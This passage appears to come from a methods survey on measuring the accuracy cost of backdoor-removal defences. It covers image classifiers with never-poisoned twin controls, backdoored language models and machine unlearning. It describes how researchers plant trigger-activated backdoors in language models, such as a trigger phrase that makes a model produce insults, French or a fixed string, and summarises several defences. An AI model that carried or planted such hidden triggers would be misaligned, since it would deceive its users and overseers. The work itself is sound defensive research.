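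In backdoor removal, the weak baseline is usually the model the defence has to repair. Tuning the other defences better can change their ranking, but it doesn't correct the measured accuracy loss for any of them, because each loss is still calculated from the same weak model. To correct it, researchers have to retrain that model and run every defence again. Retraining can also change the security results, as it did in Xu and colleagues' BadNets tests.

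Researchers rank repair methods on the same weak model, but each adversarial training method trains its own network, so any difference in weight decay or stopping time directly affects the ranking. The gain-score problem mainly affects backdoor removal, because adversarial training usually has no earlier model to measure a gain from.

The two problems can also occur together. In the original paper on anti-backdoor learning, the under-trained unprotected model was both the reference for accuracy and the starting point for NAD, a rival defence.

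## Running the same defence on a model that was never poisoned

Retraining a weak unprotected model with a better recipe corrects the baseline, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss comes from removing the backdoor. Pruning and fine-tuning change any network, so some of the loss might have occurred without a backdoor. Running the same defence on an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned shows how much accuracy a clean model loses, and this amount can be subtracted from the poisoned model's loss. Xu and colleagues measured the clean model's loss for the main repair methods.

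### How the control works

The procedure for one random seed has five steps:

1. Train the unprotected model on poisoned data and check that the attack works. Xu and colleagues require an attack success rate of at least 90%.
2. Put the original picture and label back in place of each poisoned one, and train the twin with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and seed.
3. Try the trigger on the twin, and reject the twin if the attack succeeds more than 5% of the time.
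4. Run the identical defence on both models, with the same settings and the same amount of clean data.
5. Record the clean accuracy and attack success of both models before and after the defence, then repeat everything with other seeds.

Sharing a seed gives the two models the same order of training data, but they still end up as different networks. Matching seeds did not narrow the confidence intervals, so researchers need to average over several seeds.

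Xu and colleagues trained most of the twins with ten poisoned pictures and some with none. Leaving out the poison changed the tare by at most 0.35 points, and only one of the nine differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

### The tare of seven defences

The table gives results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned and a clean-data budget of 5%. Each figure is an average over eleven seeds, except for Neural Cleanse, where it is an average over the eight seeds in which the defence removed the backdoor. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative accuracy loss is a gain. The table leaves out ABL, which severely damages most clean models.

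| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | 95% interval for the tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.01 | +0.13 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| NAD | +2.10 | +0.33 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | +1.05 | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| Neural Cleanse | +1.53 | +1.31 | 0.10 to 2.51 |
| ANP | +6.50 | +2.49 | 0.39 to 4.60 |
| SAU | +1.39 | +2.70 | 2.31 to 3.08 |
| I-BAU | +3.85 | +5.70 | 3.99 to 7.42 |

On average, these defences lowered the accuracy of poisoned models by 2.34 points and that of clean models by 1.98. All seven lowered the clean models' accuracy, though the intervals for Neural Cleanse and ANP only just exclude zero.

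Fine-tuning barely reduces a clean model's accuracy. It lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 93.6% in the twins and from 91.6% to 90.6% in the poisoned models, so a clean model would have lost only 0.13 of the reported 1.01 points. Even 0.13 may be an overestimate, because twins with no poisoned pictures lost only 0.07 points, with an interval that includes zero.

SAU lowered the unpoisoned twins' accuracy from 93.7% to 91.0%, almost twice the reported drop of 1.39 points. The poisoned models fell from 91.6% to about 90.3%. SAU brings both kinds of model to similar accuracies, so the one that starts higher loses more. The reported drop is small partly because poisoning had already lowered the models' accuracy.

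This matters to someone who runs a defence as a precaution. If a model has a backdoor with probability *p*, the average accuracy loss is

(1 − *p*) × tare + *p* × reported cost.

If a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, SAU loses about 2.6 points of accuracy on average and NAD about 0.5, even though SAU's reported loss is smaller (1.39 points against 2.10). SAU has the smaller average loss only if the chance of a backdoor is above about 77%. Xu and colleagues found that four pairs of defences switched order in this way on BadNets when backdoors were uncommon, but none of these reversals held up on WaNet or Blended.

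ANP's tare depends heavily on how strongly it prunes. BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real defender could not do. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that does not depend on attack success, ANP's tare on BadNets rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. They had predicted that the tares under the two rules would be within a point of each other.

The other tares were similar for four more attacks whose models were trained with a properly decaying learning rate. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the unpoisoned twins by 0.11 to 0.24 points, NAD by 0.22 to 0.47, and fine-pruning by 0.91 to 1.12. These three defences removed the backdoor from only 1 of 69 poisoned models under the four attacks, so their reported accuracy losses there don't measure the effect of removing a backdoor. The tare is still meaningful because a twin has no backdoor to remove.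 However, it depends on how the twin was trained, and is negative for these three defences if the learning rate never decays.

### Earlier tests on clean models

Researchers had run defences on clean models before, as Li and colleagues did with ABL and NAD in 2021, but such tests remained uncommon. In their survey, Abad and colleagues found that most papers did not discuss what happens when there is no attack. More have done so in recent years, though often vaguely. Xu and colleagues checked the six papers that introduced fine-pruning, NAD, ANP, Neural Cleanse, FT-SAM and BackdoorBench, and found that none ran its defence on a clean model.

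Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report clean accuracy with the defence applied and no backdoor present. They tested this condition themselves, and many of the defences lowered accuracy noticeably without any attack. On CIFAR-100, averaged over several networks, accuracy after I-BAU was 39.6% with no poisoned data and 38.2% with 20% of the data poisoned. Accuracy after BaDExpert, another defence in the same test, was 82.4% with no poisoned data, so the networks were capable of much higher accuracy. I-BAU would therefore have done almost all of its damage to a clean model too. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which may not suit this dataset.

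The closest check on the BadNets results comes from *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a new defence called TSC. The method relies on the fact that reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its answers. It makes a reordered copy of the backdoored network and uses clean data to train a path of intermediate models between the two. Models partway along this path tend to lose the backdoor, and a second path back towards the original restores some of the clean accuracy.

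In an appendix, Peng and colleagues list the accuracy of a never-poisoned model after each defence. The table compares the losses with the BadNets results above. Both groups used PreAct-ResNet18, 5% clean data and BackdoorBench's code.

| Defence | Loss on clean models, Xu and colleagues | Loss on a clean model, Peng and colleagues | Reported cost, Xu and colleagues | Reported cost, Peng and colleagues |
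|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 1.05 | 1.02 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| SAU | 2.70 | 3.15 | 1.39 | 0.89 |
| I-BAU | 5.70 | 5.65 | 3.85 | 3.18 |
| ANP | 2.49 | 10.03 | 6.50 | 7.60 |

The two groups' results agree closely for the first three defences, which both groups found lowered the clean model's accuracy more than the poisoned model's. Their results differ for ANP, probably because of the pruning threshold, which Peng and colleagues fixed in advance. TSC lowered accuracy by 2.00 points on the clean model and 1.54 points on the BadNets model. Both groups used the same software, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what would happen with other code.

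The accuracy loss also depends on the dataset. SAU lowered the clean model's accuracy by 2.36 points on the GTSRB road signs and by 7.39 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-pruning's loss rose from 0.09 to 2.10 points between the same two datasets. The loss measured on a clean CIFAR-10 model is therefore a poor estimate of the loss on a harder task.

Some of the accuracy gains that Peng and colleagues report on poisoned models disappear on clean ones. They applied the TSC defence to image encoders, which are networks trained without labels to supply features to other classifiers. With a backdoored encoder, TSC appeared to raise a house-number classifier's accuracy from 63.12% to 64.13%. With a clean encoder, it lowered accuracy from 66.57% to 63.41%.

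A clean model is a proper control only if it has the same training recipe as the poisoned one. FT-SAM raised the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' WaNet model by 3.17 points but lowered that of their clean model by 1.80. The WaNet model started at 90.56% and the clean model at 93.12%, which suggests that they trained the WaNet model on BackdoorBench's usual schedule for that attack, without annealing. The recipes therefore probably differed, so the five-point gap can't be attributed to removing WaNet. FT-SAM also improved the clean models that Xu and colleagues trained with the WaNet recipe, without annealing.

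In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) repair a backdoored language model by replacing some of its parts with the matching parts of another model. They also tested this defence on clean models. Like Peng and colleagues, they put this test in an appendix and did not subtract the loss on clean models from the loss on poisoned models.

### What poisoning adds to the cost

Subtracting the tare from the reported cost may seem to give the price of removing the backdoor, but it doesn't. As before, let *U* and *D* be the poisoned model's accuracy before and after the defence, and *T* and *T′* the twin's. There are two natural ways to estimate what poisoning adds:

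difference-in-differences = (*U* − *D*) − (*T* − *T′*)

direct comparison = *T′* − *D*.

The first compares how much accuracy the two models lose, which is the interaction with poisoning described earlier. The second directly compares their accuracy after the defence. It is always larger than the first by *T* − *U*, the gap between the models before the defence. That gap averaged 2.06 points in the BadNets tests, enough to change the sign of some results.

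| Defence | Difference-in-differences | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +0.88 | +2.94 |
| NAD | +1.77 | +3.83 |
| ANP | +4.01 | +6.07 |
| Neural Cleanse | +0.22 | +2.28 |
| Fine-pruning | −1.27 | +0.80 |
| SAU | −1.31 | +0.76 |
| I-BAU | −1.85 | +0.21 |
| Average | +0.36 | +2.42 |

Two hypothetical defences show what is wrong with each estimate. The first removes the backdoor without changing either model's accuracy. The direct comparison still gives a loss of 2.06 points, because it includes the accuracy that the poison had already destroyed. The second defence retrains both models so thoroughly that they finish at the same accuracy. Difference-in-differences then gives a loss of −2.06 points, as if removing the backdoor had improved accuracy, when the poisoned model has only caught up with the clean one.

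A better comparison would use a never-poisoned model that starts at the poisoned model's accuracy. Researchers have to lower the clean model's accuracy to get there, and the result depends on how they do it, as Xu and colleagues found with wrong labels and missing data. If poison acts like wrong labels, removal lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points on average in the BadNets tests. If it acts like missing data, the average loss is about zero. Both figures are extrapolated from smaller starting gaps on a different network.

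Xu and colleagues also tried to imitate poisoning more closely. They put the trigger on 1% of the training pictures but gave those pictures various wrong labels, so that the trigger was not tied to any one class. This did not lower clean accuracy, so they had no weakened model to test.

The difference-in-differences and direct-comparison estimates are closer together when the poison does less harm. In a separate set of ResNet-18 models with 5% BadNets poison, the poisoned models started only 0.41 points less accurate than clean ones. The defences that removed the backdoor lowered accuracy by an average of 2.51 points on poisoned models and 2.49 on clean ones. That leaves a loss of 0.02 points by difference-in-differences and 0.43 by direct comparison.

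The evidence does not settle which estimate is closer to the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, so Xu and colleagues leave the reported accuracy loss uncorrected and publish two figures beside it: the loss when the same defence is run on a never-poisoned model, and the direct comparison. For fine-tuning, NAD and ANP, poisoning adds to the loss under both estimates and under both assumptions about how poison lowers accuracy. For the other four defences, whether poisoning increases or reduces the loss depends on which estimate and assumption are used.

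### When the comparison breaks down

The accuracy lost on a poisoned model can be attributed to removing the backdoor only if the backdoor is really gone, but a defence can also meet the 5% limit on attack success by destroying the model. An early version of the ANP code that Xu and colleagues wrote produced models that counted as successes despite having 10% clean accuracy.

They therefore also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of its value before the defence. In their wider tests, this limit excluded 48 runs of reconstructive neuron pruning and 14 runs of ABL. The limit is generous, since a model can lose 19 points and still count as repaired.

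Counting only successful runs can bias the average accuracy loss. In the ResNet-18 tests, it was 2.51 points over successful removals and 2.11 over all runs. Stronger settings remove more backdoors and also reduce accuracy more, which probably explains the difference. The difference-in-differences estimate hardly changed, from 0.04 points over all runs to 0.02 over the successful ones.

The twin can also fail as a control. Poisoning ten of 50,000 pictures is not enough to plant BadNets, but with the Blended attack it produced twins with attack success of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for models that had never seen that trigger. Poisoning only one picture produced acceptable twins. The twins for Sig and Trojan also failed the 5% test, so Xu and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from them.

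Neural Cleanse's tare depends on how often its detector gives a false alarm, which happened on 5 of the 11 BadNets twins. Those five lost an average of 2.71 points of accuracy to the repair, while the other six lost nothing. When Xu and colleagues forced the repair on clean ResNet-18 models, the loss was 3.40 points. In Peng and colleagues' test, the detector correctly found nothing and the clean model kept all its accuracy. An average tare can therefore hide both how often a defence gives false alarms and how much accuracy is lost to each one.

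### A clean stand-in for the twin

When nobody knows which pictures the attacker altered, Xu and colleagues replace the twin with a separately trained clean model, a method they call TARE-Z. If that model's accuracy after the defence is *S′*, TARE-Z estimates the direct comparison, *T′* − *D*, as *S′* − *D*. The error is *S′* − *T′*, the difference in accuracy between the two clean models after the same defence.

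This error averages about zero over many seeds, but a single estimate can be far off. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, the typical error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points, because these defences leave clean models with similar accuracy each time. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, it was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, which is larger than many of the accuracy losses researchers want to measure.

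Even with the smaller errors, researchers can't measure fine-tuning's tare of 0.13 points on a well-trained model, but they can detect the false gain of about two points on a model whose learning rate never decayed. To check whether one clean model is enough, they can run the defence on two or three and see how much the results vary. If the results vary by more than the effect of interest, researchers need to average over more models.

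The stand-in must be trained with the same recipe as the poisoned model, since a weaker or stronger recipe would bias the estimate. A stand-in with a different architecture can at best help rank defences. TARE-Z is also of limited use to someone who has downloaded a suspicious model and has only 2,500 clean pictures. Anyone with enough clean data to train the stand-in could use the stand-in instead of the suspicious model. The method is more useful to researchers who test defences on poisoned models published by others.

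### A reporting standard

The evidence supports a short list of things to report whenever a defence changes a model:

- The full training recipe of every model, with the same recipe for the poisoned model and its twin. If the defence includes its own training from scratch, the comparison also needs an undefended model trained with the defence's recipe.
- A reference model close to the architecture's ordinary accuracy. For PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, that is 93% to 94% after 100 epochs with a decaying learning rate. If the poison pulls the unprotected model well below this, the clean twin's accuracy belongs beside it.
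- Clean accuracy and attack success for each model before and after the defence, so that readers can calculate the cost against any reference they choose.
- Accuracy costs with their signs. An apparent gain should stay visible instead of becoming zero, because it often reveals a weak reference.
- The clean-data budget and the number of training epochs the defence used, since both can change the cost by several points.
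- Results from several seeds, with the number of attacks that worked and the number of backdoors removed. Eleven seeds fixed fine-tuning's tare to within 0.1 points but I-BAU's only to within 1.7. When Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half.
- The twin's accuracy loss, along with its attack success before the defence. For a defence that acts only on detection, this should include the false-alarm rate and the loss after a false alarm.

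Most of this comparison fits in one table row. For fine-tuning on BadNets, the row shows accuracy falling from 91.6% to 90.6% for the poisoned model and from 93.7% to 93.6% for its never-poisoned twin. It also lists the attack success rate after fine-tuning (1.5%), the amount of clean data (5%) and the number of seeds (eleven).

For a single attack, the control roughly doubles the computing time, because researchers train a second model and run every defence on it. The increase would be much smaller for a benchmark, since attacks with the same training recipe could largely share clean models. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the clean models for five such attacks differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 points.

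Their full table of clean-model measurements, covering seven attacks and eight defences, took 118 GPU-hours, or about five days on one GPU. All their experiments with BackdoorBench took at least 328 GPU-hours. By comparison, the 2,798 successful runs in Abad and colleagues' study took more than 170 days of computing time. Tests of this kind need a lot of computing time on large datasets, but for the small CIFAR-10 networks that most papers use, including a few unpoisoned counterparts adds little.

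## Reference models in backdoor removal for language models

Attackers who backdoor a language model usually don't train it from scratch. In most experiments, researchers take a capable model and train it a little further on examples that include some poisoned ones, until a phrase such as "BadMagic" makes it answer ordinary questions with an insult. They can then measure the cost of a defence against at least three models:

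- The original model, before the attacker's training. The difference combines the effects of that training and the defence.
- The backdoored model. The difference shows what the defence changed, as in most image experiments.
- A clean counterpart, which is the original model after the same further training without the poison. This is the closest equivalent to the never-poisoned twin.

A defender who suspects that a fine-tuned version of a public model contains a backdoor can use the original model instead, but loses whatever the fine-tuning added.

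For language models, clean accuracy is measured with a set of capability tests. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, HellaSwag has the model choose the most sensible ending to a passage, and ARC-Easy contains school science questions. In MT-Bench, another language model grades open-ended answers out of ten. Further training can raise some of these scores and lower others, so the measured loss of capability depends on the tests chosen as well as the reference model.

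### The cost of further training

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and each model had eight backdoors. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three rare words. One switched the output to French, for example, and another made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB".

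The researchers planted the eight backdoors by training for 50 steps on educational web pages, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. The Gaperon models already had two of the eight from their original training. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained for another 20 steps on similar pages. In 1% of these, the trigger appeared but the text continued normally, which taught the model to ignore the trigger.

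The control was the backdoored model trained for 20 more steps on pages without triggers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoors stayed active, so the extra training on clean text was not enough to remove them.

The table shows MMLU scores for four of the six models. The scores after removal are averages over the eight removal runs, and the drops in score are in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Backdoored | Control | After removal | Cost from original | Cost from backdoored |
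|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.9 | +6.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.7 | +5.0 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.7 | −6.4 | +0.3 |

Backdoor removal appears to reduce accuracy very little when the result is compared with the backdoored model. Compared with the original model, removal seems to lower Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by more than six points and raise Gaperon-8B's by just as much, but nearly all of each change happened before removal began.

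The table omits Gaperon-1B, which scored about 24% throughout, no better than guessing among four answers. It also omits Llama-3.2-1B, because the scores listed for the original model are identical to Qwen3-1.7B's on all three tests. This is probably a copying error, and it would make Llama-3.2-1B's drop look like 24 points.

Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop from the original models to "the cost of continual pretraining itself", meaning further training on general text, arguing that the control model shows the same drop as the others. But the control started from the backdoored model, which had already gone through the 50 poisoned steps. The comparison shows that the removal training did not cause the drop, but not how much of it came from the ordinary web pages and how much from the poison.

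Their explanation is plausible, since at most 8% of the examples were poisoned. Testing it would require training the original model for the same 50 steps without poison. The learning rate may matter too, because they held it constant after a short warm-up, as BackdoorBench did for WaNet. Nobody has tested whether lowering the rate at the end of training would restore some of the lost points.

They also state that every trained model stayed within 0.5 points of its original on all three tests, but their own figures for Qwen3 and Gaperon-8B contradict this. The measured drop also depends on the test. Planting the backdoors lowered Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU score by 6.3 points and its HellaSwag score by 4.5, but raised its ARC-Easy score by 4.5, so the average drop across the three tests is only 2.1 points.

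Further training does not always reduce capability this much. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), every model's average score over thirteen tests stayed within one point of the original's. These figures are for the best variant of each model, so they may slightly understate the loss, but they suggest that the loss depends on the training recipe.

Backdoor training can also improve a model, which makes a later defence look more damaging. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for two training methods. Models that gained capability while learning the backdoor lost more of it under a defence called CROW. The paper attributes this to the same parameters supporting both the backdoor and the new capability. A higher starting score could produce a larger loss even without such an overlap, as it did in the image experiments.

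### Gains without removal

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) lists scores for both a clean model and the backdoored one. Its defence, BD-VAX, plants several new backdoors in copies of the suspicious model. For each copy, it also trains a second copy on the clean examples alone. Subtracting one copy's parameters from the other's cancels most of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, leaving the changes due to the new backdoor.

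BD-VAX then looks for parts of the network that change in a similar way for every new backdoor. It resets those parts in the suspicious model and fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples. The defence uses matched clean models to find the backdoor, but Li and Kim do not use them to measure how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

The next table shows their results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with a BadNets backdoor that triggers insults. The defences could change all of the model's parameters.

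| Model | Attack success | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 6.27 |
| Backdoored | 59.30% | 3.52 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 60.0% | 5.76 |
| After CROW | 21.11% | 5.54 |
| After BD-VAX | 2.51% | 5.68 |

BD-VAX raises the MT-Bench score by 2.16 compared with the backdoored model, but leaves it 0.59 below the clean one. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the score slightly more and has no effect on the backdoor. The gain therefore comes from repairing the damage done by the attacker's training, and is almost no evidence of whether the backdoor is gone. The same happened with the larger LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, where fine-tuning raised the score from 3.86 to 5.92 while attack success stayed at almost 80%.

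Li and Kim do not present these gains as a benefit of BD-VAX. They claim that it keeps utility close to the clean model's, which is the more demanding comparison. The multiple-choice results support this claim well. When BD-VAX could change only an adapter, a small add-on to the model, average accuracy on eight tests was 66.54%, against 66.30% for the clean model and 62.78% for the backdoored one. The MT-Bench results support it less well, because about a fifth of the lost score was still missing after full-model repair.

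In the main text, "clean" could mean either the original chat model or one fine-tuned on the unpoisoned part of the attacker's data. If it means the original, the remaining gap includes any harm from ordinary fine-tuning.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) measures capability only against the backdoored model. Its method, NEEDLE, requires a known trigger. NEEDLE compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger, then edits the parameters so that the model can no longer produce the difference. It is also designed to preserve the activity involved in refusing harmful requests. Unlike the other defences in the paper's comparison, it involves no further training.

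The table gives their averages over six attacks on Qwen3-4B. The capability loss is a percentage of the backdoored model's score.

| Defence | Attack success | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | – |
| NEEDLE | 5.00% | +0.72% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.42% | −2.00% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger present | 29.58% | −1.90% |
| BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% |
| CROW | 63.25% | +4.49% |

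Three of the defences that train the model appear to improve it, even though the backdoor often survives. Their training may restore capability that the attacker's training reduced, or add capability that the original model lacked. The original model's scores would help distinguish these explanations. If the attacker's training did reduce capability, NEEDLE's loss would also be larger than 0.72% when measured from the original model.

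Kim and colleagues also measure how far each defence shifts the model's next-word probabilities on clean prompts, again compared with the backdoored model. NEEDLE shifts them least. By this measure, a defence that perfectly restored the original model could score worse than one that left the attacker's other changes in place. This reference follows from their scenario, in which the defender has no access to the original model. But they trained the backdoored models themselves, so they could also have reported the comparison with the original.

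Li and Kim judge retained utility against a clean model, while Kim and colleagues judge it against the backdoored model. Both groups used attacks from the benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024), which evaluates them by success rate. That metric requires no reference model for capability, so using the same attacks doesn't make papers' utility losses comparable.

Other recent papers compare scores before and after removal. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), average utility barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56, but individual results ranged from a gain of 0.26 to a loss of 0.38.

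*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score rose after backdoor removal. The defence plants a second, known backdoor and then removes it, which also weakens the unknown one. Just before the removal phase, the model therefore contains both backdoors, and a gain over that model may not be a gain over the one the defender started with.

### Tests on clean language models

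A few researchers, including Tong and colleagues, have run language-model defences on models without a backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) does this for ProtoPurify, which learns what backdoors typically change in a model's parameters and suppresses similar changes in a suspicious model. It compares the accuracy of clean fine-tuned models before and after the defence and reports that the models keep their utility. A clean model should contain few backdoor-like changes, so the defence has little to suppress.

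Xu and colleagues tried their full twin comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, using eight pairs of backdoored and never-poisoned models. They reported that the defence lowered the MMLU score by 11.46 points from that of the backdoored model. None of the eight never-poisoned twins responded to the trigger before the defence, so they were valid controls. However, nobody would use these defence settings in practice, and Xu and colleagues call the check exploratory and state that "no claim rests on it". The figure should not be read as the usual loss from removing a backdoor from a language model.

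There is therefore much less evidence for language models than for small image classifiers. The results above show that changing the reference model can greatly change the measured performance loss, but they do not include a controlled experiment like the one on WaNet's learning rate.

### The comparison with machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining the whole model. Researchers in this field already judge success by comparison with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. But according to Xu and colleagues, they still measure lost utility against the model before unlearning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) is one exception. It describes a measure of retained performance that uses a retrained model as the baseline.

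Results from image generators show how much the choice of reference model can matter. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, tested methods for removing an artist's style from a generator. Retained accuracy, the share of images in other styles that a classifier recognised correctly, was 98% before unlearning and 93% for a model retrained without the unwanted styles.

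After a method called SalUn removed Picasso's style, retained accuracy was 92%, six points below the original model but only one below the retrained model. In the test with Van Gogh's style, retained accuracy was 94%, four points below the original model and one above the retrained model. However, SalUn had hardly removed Van Gogh's style, since the classifier still recognised it in 74% of the images that should have lost it.

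The retrained model may be a weak reference. Cho and colleagues trained it without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, while each unlearned model had to forget only one of them. If the test covered all 49 remaining styles, two of those styles were missing from the retrained model's training data. Failing on those two would lower its accuracy from 98% to about 94%, which would explain most of the gap. A fairer reference would be trained on every style except the one that the unlearned model had to forget.

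The choice of reference answers also affects how well a model seems to have forgotten. In a test with facts about invented authors, Cho and colleagues scored how closely the probabilities that an unlearned language model gave to certain answers matched those of a retrained model, with zero as the closest match. Unlearning appeared to improve the score from −20.73 to −5.03 when they used reworded answers. With the original answers, the unlearned model scored −31.05, and it could still repeat facts it was supposed to have forgotten.

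They therefore propose comparing the two models on answers that the models themselves generate. If *p* is the probability that the retrained model gives to an answer and *q* is the unlearned model's, their measure is

FADE = average of log(*p*/*q*) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(*q*/*p*) over the unlearned model's answers.

The distance between two models is zero if they behave identically. Two models retrained with different random seeds still differ slightly, so Cho and colleagues use that difference as a practical target. For Picasso's style, the target was 1.03. The original model was 86.0 away from the retrained one, and SalUn increased the distance to 213.3. A model can therefore come within a point of the retrained model's accuracy and still behave very differently.

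*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) found a similar conflict in models that process pictures and text. Of the unlearned models that still worked well, 78% had moved closer to the retrained model's scores, but 94% had moved further from it in their internal activity. Researchers who have a good reference model therefore still have to decide what to compare.

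Retraining a large language model from scratch is often too expensive. When it is, *Position* (2026) recommends that unlearning researchers use the best practical substitute and state what it is. Backdoor researchers often have an easier task, because they planted the backdoor in a short training run and can repeat that run without the poison. For Bouger and colleagues' Qwen3 and Llama models, the repeat run would take 50 training steps per model, compared with the 160 they used to remove the eight backdoors one at a time.
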